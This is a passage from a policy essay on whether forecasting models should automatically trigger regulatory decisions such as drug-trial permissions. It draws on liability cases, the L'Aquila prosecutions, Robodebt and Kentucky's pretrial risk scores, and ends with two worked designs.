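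Adding an override could make compensation harder to get. If an official *may* stop a trial, choosing not to is probably a discretionary decision, which protects the government from liability. An official who *must* stop it after a specified warning, however, breaks a mandatory instruction by failing to act. Legislators who want both human judgment and compensation therefore need to specify at least some situations in which the official must act.

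The Act covers government employees but not contractors, so an injured volunteer could sue a private supplier under state law. The supplier might defend itself by citing Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), a case about a military helicopter in which the Supreme Court protected manufacturers that follow reasonably precise government specifications and warn of the dangers they know about. Courts might not extend this protection to a forecasting model, but if they did, the volunteer might be unable to recover money from either the government or the supplier.

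### What forecasters owe the people who rely on them

The First Circuit's *Honour Brown, et al. v. United States of America* (1986) is about a badly wrong weather forecast that people trusted. On November 21, 1980, two lobster boats left Massachusetts for Georges Bank, a fishing ground far offshore, after the National Weather Service predicted good weather. By the time the Service issued a gale warning early the next morning, the boats were already in the storm. Winds eventually exceeded 70 knots, and waves reached 30 to 40 feet. One boat sank, killing three of its crew, and a man on the other was swept overboard.

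A weather buoy on Georges Bank had been giving erratic wind readings since September, so the government had stopped sending those readings to its forecasters. It planned to replace the buoy, but two possible replacements had drifted away. The trial judge found that accurate readings would have let forecasters predict the storm in time. According to WeatherWise, the judge awarded the families $1.25 million.

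The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed this. The families had relied on an earlier case in which the government let a lighthouse go out while still listing it as working. The judges said the lighthouse case involved a false statement of fact, whereas a weather forecast is "a prediction of indeterminate reliability". The government could decide how much to spend on predicting the weather. If it owed damages whenever an expert convinced a judge it should have done better, the cost would have no limit. Other courts have agreed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Aviation Underwriters Inc v United States opposition* cites a 2001 ruling that protected the weather service after it failed to warn of riptides.

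This would help the people who run Model M, but the comparison isn't perfect. The fishermen chose whether to sail and were allowed to regardless of the forecast, whereas a forecast below 2% would legally start a trial. The agency would also have to tell the public that it had validated the model. If that validation had expired, or had never covered this type of drug, the statement would be false, much as the lighthouse listing was. Even a court that protected the forecast itself might treat the claim of validation as a statement of fact.

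The families also complained that nobody had told mariners about the missing wind data. The judges ruled that the weather service had discretion over whether to publish such details. An agency with no specific duty to disclose could therefore probably keep quiet about a gap in Model M's data without facing a claim.

Italian prosecutors have used criminal law to hold experts responsible for a risk assessment. In early 2009, a long series of small tremors frightened people in the town of L'Aquila, and on March 31 a government commission of experts met there to assess the risk. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

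After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, prosecutors argued that six scientists and a government official had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured the public, so that some people who would normally have slept outside after a tremor stayed in their homes. The prosecutors accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake. The scientists were convicted but never served their sentences, although newspapers often reported that they had gone to jail for failing to predict it. An appeals court acquitted all six in 2014. It upheld part of the case against the official, who had said in a television interview before the experts met that scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. The court cut his sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court confirmed the result in 2015.

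The appeals court was right to treat assessing a risk and reassuring the public as separate acts. A supplier that publishes a forecast of 1.4% is telling people that about one such trial in 70 will cause serious harm. An agency head who announces that the model has shown the trial to be safe is making a different claim, and should answer for it.

Threatening forecasters with prison would also distort their forecasts, because prosecutors can identify the people harmed by a wrong approval but not those harmed by a wrong refusal. A frightened supplier could protect its staff by adding a percentage point to every forecast, which in this example would turn 1.4% into 2.4% and block the trial. Criminal penalties make much more sense for hiding a rat study than for making an honest forecast that turns out badly.

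### Does a human signature restore accountability?

Requiring an official to sign every decision can make a faulty system look acceptable without making it much safer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He found that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and have trouble judging how accurate an algorithm is.

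Some of the research behind this conclusion used volunteers with little training, and an FDA toxicologist might well do better. But an official who has to approve 200 forecasts in a 40-hour week has 12 minutes for each, and even with a month, the official wouldn't find a study that the company had hidden. Green wants agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. That is reasonable, and an agency could test its oversight by planting faulty forecasts and counting how many the officials catch.

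The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares these officials to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, the pilots made serious mistakes, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice in handling the plane manually at that height.

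The official who let the liver trial start could easily end up in the same position, because only their name is on the permission. Firing them would satisfy some of the demand for punishment, but the agency would keep a model that had almost no information about this type of drug.

Robodebt gives some support to both sides of this argument. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission criticised the system as too rigid and said trustworthy automation needs "human agency at its centre". Caseworkers might have cleared many of the debts by phoning employers. But people had approved the scheme, right up to cabinet, and another signature from someone who didn't check the method, or didn't want to know, would have changed nothing.

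### Auditing a model and auditing a committee

Supporters of automation argue that it can make responsibility easier to trace. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made this case in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). People may not know why they made a decision, or may lie about it. But investigators with suitable records can examine an algorithm's data and change one input at a time to see how the output changes.

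In the liver case, an investigator could load the exact version of Model M, enter the original application and get 1.4% again. Adding the rat study would change the forecast to 3%, which proves that the omission made the difference. The investigator could then search for every other trial whose forecast relied on fewer than ten similar drugs. Investigators can't examine a committee's decisions this way, because its members can't forget what happened and vote again, and the minutes may leave out what persuaded them.

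This advantage is probably the best argument that a trigger could improve accountability. It requires the agency to keep each version of the model, the inputs and a record of every change, and to give outsiders access. The royal commission recommended that governments publish the algorithms they use for automated decisions so that independent experts can scrutinise them, and that they consider giving a body the power to audit those decisions. According to BTW Media, the government still listed important parts of this work as ongoing as of March 2026.

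Rerunning a model can't show why an agency bought it or who ignored a warning about it. Anyone could check the method behind Robodebt, which was simple division, but investigators had to question officials and read their emails to learn why the scheme had lasted so long. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems.

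### Compensation funds, appeals and a duty to suspend

Some injuries in permitted trials will be no one's fault, so lawsuits are a poor way to compensate the people hurt. A fund could pay injured volunteers without requiring them to prove negligence. Congress created such a fund for vaccine injuries in 1986, and a small tax on each dose pays for it.

For drug trials, each company could pay a fee into a fund based on its trial's forecast chance of harm. If a harmful trial costs the fund $10 million on average, a trial with a 1.4% forecast would pay $140,000. With 500 trials a year at an average of 1%, the fund would collect $50 million. Comparing payouts with fees would also provide a regular check on the model. If the fund kept paying out $100 million a year, the forecasts would be about half as high as they should be. Companies would have another reason to seek a low forecast, so the fund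 should be able to recover its money from any company that hid data.

The fees should come from companies, not the agency's budget. An agency that pays for every injury but pays nothing when it blocks a good drug will tend to reject too many drugs.

Appeals and court review do little for volunteers, who can't appeal before anyone knows they will be hurt. To protect them, the agency needs a duty to suspend the model when something goes wrong. A single injury shouldn't trigger suspension, since about five harmful trials a year are normal in this example. If the forecasts are right and trials are independent, the chance of 11 or more harmful trials in a year is only a bit over 1%, so the rule could require suspension at 11. But if the true risks were twice the forecasts, the count would reach 11 in only about 42% of years, so the agency would also need to suspend the model whenever staff or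 outsiders found a serious defect, such as a type of drug that the validation had missed.

A suspension could cover only the affected type of drug, with human reviewers taking over those applications. The duty should be mandatory, so that under Berkovitz an agency that ignored it would risk having to pay damages. It should also cover trials that are already running, because switching off the model does not protect volunteers who are still taking a drug it cleared.

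## Would automatic decisions be more predictable, and how much human discretion should remain?

A company that begins developing a drug today may not apply for approval until the mid-2030s. By then the regulator may have new leaders who want different evidence. An automatic trigger could reduce that uncertainty, because the company could read the rule before spending money on development.

In *Promoting Regulatory Prediction*, the law professors Masur and Nash (2021) use the example of a power plant to explain why such uncertainty also hurts the public. An electricity company choosing between a wind farm and a coal plant has to guess how strictly the government will limit greenhouse gases. If it can't tell, it may build the coal plant because that looks financially safer. Politicians may then find the plant hard to close and exempt it from later rules, so it pollutes for decades. Similarly,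 a drug company that can afford to develop only one compound may pick a near copy of an existing drug over a more useful new one, because it knows what regulators will ask for with the copy.

Masur and Nash doubt that anyone can easily forecast what regulators will do. Major regulations are rare and differ from one another, the relevant information is scattered among many people, and a company that pieces it together can't charge the others who benefit. Their preferred remedy, with reservations, is to make companies publish their own predictions of government action, which would still leave the decisions to officials. A binding rule addresses the same problem, since a company has less need to guess what an official will think if the law already fixes the answer.

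In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody works out what the law requires. Legislators set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which is a rule, before anyone drives. If the law instead bans driving at an excessive speed, which is a standard, a court decides afterwards what was excessive. A rule takes more effort to write but less to apply and obey, so rules suit situations that come up often. That favours an automatic trigger for early trials, which companies propose by the hundred, over one for approving a drug unlike any other.

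Companies can plan around a rule only if they expect the regulator to keep to it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can get worse results overall by making what looks like the best decision each time. Patents are one of their examples. Once somebody has invented a product, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it. But if a government cancelled patents for this reason, there would soon be few new inventions.

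A drug regulator can also be tempted to abandon its announced standard. It may say that it wants survival data, then receive an application with only one weak trial, for a disease with no other treatment, while dying patients campaign for approval. Approving the drug may be the kindest decision in that case, but if companies expect such approvals, they will run more weak trials. An automatic rule prevents the regulator from giving in to pressure in individual cases.

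An agency under pressure can still change whatever parts of the system remain adjustable. The Interior Department kept its Colorado River thresholds but changed the lake level it compared with them, and a drug agency could keep its 2% limit but replace the model. To make a credible commitment, the drug agency would also have to restrict changes to the model and its data.

### When nobody can read the rule

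A forecasting model doesn't fit neatly into Kaplow's distinction between rules, whose content is set before people act, and standards, whose content is set afterward. Suppose the law permits every trial with a forecast below 2%, but a company can get its forecast only by applying. The threshold is fixed in advance, as in a rule, but the company finds out what the law requires only after it has designed the drug, as it would under a standard. Under a standard, though, it could at least ask an official what was wrong.

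This problem would be severe in Abaluck's scheme for frontier AI, which hides both the models and their explanations from the laboratories. Abaluck hopes this will make the laboratories more careful. But they would have to guess which precautions would lower the forecast, so a law with an exact numerical threshold could be no more predictable than a strict official.

Model updates can also make results harder to predict. A company could design a trial using version 4 of Model M, get a forecast of 1.8%, and discover on the day it applies that version 5 gives 2.2%. The result would change even though the drug and the legal limit had stayed the same.

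A small change in the inputs can also reverse a result, even with a simple public formula. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the 12-question table that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013 to predict whether people awaiting trial would miss court or commit another crime. A pending case added seven points. A previous misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a verified local address added two each. Someone with all four scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. From June 2011, that score came with a recommendation against money bail, which a person has to pay to leave jail. If staff also couldn't verify the person's means of support, perhaps because an employer didn't answer the phone, the score was 14 and came without that recommendation.

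### Fixed versions, test cases and human review near the threshold

A regulator could freeze the model for a year and publish any replacement six months before it takes effect. It would sometimes have to use a model it knew was slightly out of date. The coal plant example suggests that regulators should not guarantee companies much more stability than this. If companies could keep whichever version was in force when they began their research, a faulty model might keep clearing their trials for a decade.

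Companies also need to see how the model behaves, but unlimited access would let them search for its mistakes. The regulator could publish 200 invented applications with the forecast for each. A company developing an antibody for arthritis could look at the invented antibodies and see how much the forecast rose when the starting dose doubled. Before each update, the regulator would run the same applications through the new version and list those whose forecasts crossed the threshold. If 30 did, companies and patient groups would have good reason to object before the change took effect. The examples would help least with applications near the threshold, because small differences between an invented application and a real one could change the result.

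The regulator could send those applications to human reviewers. Suppose the legal limit is still 2%, but a company gets automatic permission only if the forecast is below 1%, and reviewers decide any case between 1% and 3%. This would also make it harder for a company to get a dangerous trial permitted by trying many versions of its plan. In the earlier example, a company that tried ten versions had a 55% chance of getting at least one forecast below 2%, but its chance of getting one below 1% would be only about 2%.

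This protection takes up reviewers' time. A trial with a true risk of 1% is well within the legal limit, but about half of such trials would need human review. The band also creates new thresholds, so forecasts of 0.99% and 1.01% would still lead to different treatment. But the company with the 1.01% forecast would get a review instead of a ban, so it would lose much less from the tiny difference.

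### What Kentucky's judges did with a recommendation

Human review helps only if people use their discretion well. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges not require money bail from anyone with a low or moderate risk score, but the law let judges override this presumption of release. In the months just before, according to McKay, 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges released people without money bail in only 32% of those cases.

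The recommendation led to few additional releases. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed it, but the rate rose by only about four points, from 63% to 67%. Stevenson's longer study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. With the additional releases, more people also missed court or committed crimes while awaiting trial.

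The recommendation had a larger effect on the type of bail that judges set. Judges had already received risk categories before the change, which helped Albright (2025) separate the recommendation's effect from the forecast's in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. For people with low or moderate scores, decisions not to require money bail increased by 50%, which would raise their share from 32% to about 48%. Judges therefore still rejected the recommendation about half the time. Releases rose much less, probably because many people had already been paying their bail and going home.

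Some of the 50% increase came from judges who had previously ignored the risk categories and now had to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase in cases near the cutoff to the recommendation itself. Another test covered people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges learned almost nothing new about them from the score, but decisions not to require money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

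Albright thinks the recommendation made judges less afraid of blame, because critics could partly blame the legislature if someone a judge released then committed a crime. An FDA official might accept a favourable forecast for the same reason, without being any more confident that the drug was safe.

Judges also overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk, according to slides by Albright. But Stevenson's study found no effect on racial gaps in detention after adjusting for regional trends. A drug regulator might also override forecasts unevenly, perhaps favouring large companies that employ former officials. The agency should publish how often it overrides the forecast for different types of applicant, because nobody could detect such a pattern from one case.

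### Release without a judge

Kentucky later took judges out of the simplest cases through a programme called Administrative Release, introduced between 2013 and 2017. Court staff released eligible people without bail and without consulting a judge. To qualify, a person needed a risk score below 8 on a new scale of 2 to 12, and all the charges had to be on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, such as shoplifting or driving without insurance. The programme also excluded some types of arrest, including those for missing court. About 21% of cases qualified.

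*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) compared eligible and ineligible people in the same counties before and after the programme began. The share of eligible people released without any bail condition rose from about 20% to 70%. It should have reached 100%, but the court data didn't record everything that affected eligibility, so some people counted as eligible probably weren't.

Eligible people spent 42% fewer hours in jail before trial. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests was small enough to be due to chance. For each additional person who missed court, the group spent a total of 26 fewer days in jail.

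These averages include many people whom a judge would have released anyway. Among people who would otherwise have had to pay money bail, an estimated 12% of those who would have come to court failed to appear because of the programme. An estimated 4.6% of those who would have avoided rearrest were rearrested because of it, although the statistical strength of this result depends on the method. Albright estimates that removing money bail spared ten people a longer stay in jail for each additional rearrest. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that trade is worthwhile, and the risk score can't be used to resolve the disagreement.

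Some of the benefit came from speed. Even people who would otherwise have owed money only if they broke the rules got out sooner, because staff didn't have to reach a judge. Staff must call a judge within 24 hours about anyone who doesn't qualify, and if they can't reach one, they mark the file and try again later (Darcy, 2026, *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*). The person presumably waits in jail in the meantime. The automatic programme still runs statewide under a new name, the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol.

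Comparing this programme with the 2011 recommendation suggests that a binding rule can change decisions that people would otherwise keep making the same way. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of automation, because the programme covered only the easiest cases.

The programme's safety depended heavily on its list of eligible charges. About 75% of all cases had a low enough risk score, but only 34% had eligible charges. The list excluded violent charges, so the model never determined whether someone accused of violence was released. It also couldn't send anyone to jail, because people with high scores went to a judge. Albright found no evidence that police or court staff manipulated who was eligible, but they had much less to gain from doing so than a drug company would.

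### Automatic pauses and automatic permissions

Kentucky's rule can only permit release, while Abaluck's can only pause AI development. Mistaken pauses are usually easier to notice and correct than mistaken permissions. A company whose trial stops by mistake knows immediately and can ask an official to review the evidence. Volunteers in a trial that should never have started may not know anything is wrong until they get hurt, and the regulator can't undo their injuries.

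Pauses still do harm. If 500 running trials each have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm every week, the rule will needlessly pause about 26 trials a year. Patients may also suffer if they suddenly lose a drug that is helping them. An automatic pause in a drug trial should therefore stop only new enrollment and dose increases, and let doctors decide whether people already taking the drug should continue. The pause should end after a week unless an official extends it. Without this limit, it could continue indefinitely, because a paused trial may produce no new results that would lower the forecast.

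Abaluck's proposed pause has no such deadline. That makes sense if restarting by mistake could kill millions of people, but evaluators who are too pessimistic could then stop development for years. A human audit should be able to correct their forecast as well as add to it.

An objection period for automatic permissions gives officials a last chance to find a problem without letting them delay a trial by doing nothing. Limiting the rule to familiar types of product would give officials more time for each application and avoid forecasts based on very few similar cases. But it would exclude many of the new drugs that patients are most eager to try. Someone would still have to decide what counts as familiar, and companies would lobby to have their products included.

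Before using any of these rules, the agency could run the model alongside its officials for a year or two. Staff would keep each forecast sealed until the officials had decided, so it couldn't influence them. This trial would show where the model and officials disagree without exposing anyone to extra risk. But companies would have no reason to manipulate forecasts that had no effect, so the trial wouldn't show whether they would behave like the German banks once forecasts triggered decisions.

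After the rule takes effect, the agency could give a random tenth of automatically permitted trials a full human review before they begin. If the model cleared 400 trials a year, officials would review 40. If officials would have refused 5% of the 400, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of the trials they would have refused. At 1%, the chance would be about a third. Random review can therefore reveal common problems but will often miss rare ones. It also keeps reviewers in practice, which will matter if the agency has to switch off the model. The selected companies would lose the faster decision.

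An expiry date would make the agency defend the rule with new evidence. The rule might, for instance, end after four years unless the agency showed that its forecasts had remained accurate. But this would make decisions less predictable, because clinical development typically takes about twice that long. An expiry date suits a rule about starting trials, which companies can plan a year or two ahead, better than it suits one about approving drugs.

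### Two worked designs

Suppose one company wants to start the first human trial of an antibody that blocks the same target as several approved antibodies. Another has finished testing a drug for a slowly progressing brain disease and wants approval. The drug is the first to use its mechanism and has improved only a surrogate endpoint. The table gives a possible design for each case, with illustrative numbers.

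| | First trial of the antibody | Approval of the brain drug |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Chance that the drug seriously harms any volunteer within 90 days under the submitted plan | Chance that a later randomised trial confirms a benefit to patients, plus a separate forecast of serious harm |
| Threshold | Below 1%, the trial may start unless an official objects. At 1% or above, officials decide. | No forecast can trigger approval. Officials decide. |
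| Objection period | 10 days for a named official | 60 days for outside experts to challenge the forecasts before officials decide |
| Monitoring | Doctors treat one volunteer first and wait a day. They report serious injuries within 24 hours. | A confirmatory trial is already recruiting at approval. Doctors record outcomes for everyone who takes the drug. |
| Reversal | A serious injury or an updated forecast above 2% stops new volunteers and higher doses for a week while officials decide what to do. | Approval ends after five years without a confirmed benefit. A high forecast of harm stops new prescriptions for two weeks while officials decide what to do. |

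The antibody is a reasonable candidate for automatic permission because the model could learn from many similar trials, and some of the most serious reactions would appear quickly. The agency should first run the model without showing its forecasts to officials, then require every automatic permission to be based on data from at least 50 comparable trials. The official could object for any stated safety reason, and would have to object if a required animal study was missing.

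This would save the company only about 20 days of the current 30-day wait. The bigger benefit might be that reviewers could spend more time on unfamiliar drugs, much as Kentucky wanted to reserve its resources for higher-risk defendants. If a fifth of 500 applications a year qualified, reviewers could do a short check on about 100, plus full reviews of the ten or so in the random sample. With an average risk of 0.5%, about one of those trials would cause serious harm every two years. The agency would have to state this expected harm openly before adopting the rule.

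Automatic approval of the brain drug would be much harder to defend. The model has no record of forecasting drugs with the same mechanism, and it could take years to find out whether its forecast was right. If the losses justified a 90% threshold, the rule would approve the drug at 91%, even though nobody could tell whether that number was accurate.

The forecast could still help officials resist pressure. They would write down their own estimate of the chance of benefit before seeing the model's, and publish both with their decision. If they approved a drug with a forecast 35% chance of benefit after a public campaign, they would have to explain why. They might have a good reason, such as a new study missing from the model's data.

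The five-year limit gives a trial time to show results in a slow disease, while avoiding the open-ended waits that have followed some accelerated approvals. Officials should be able to extend it once if the confirmatory trial has trouble recruiting, because otherwise patients could lose a drug that works. In the United States, Congress would need to authorize both the expiry and the automatic stop on new prescriptions. The company would have less certainty than the antibody's maker, so its investors would probably demand a higher return.
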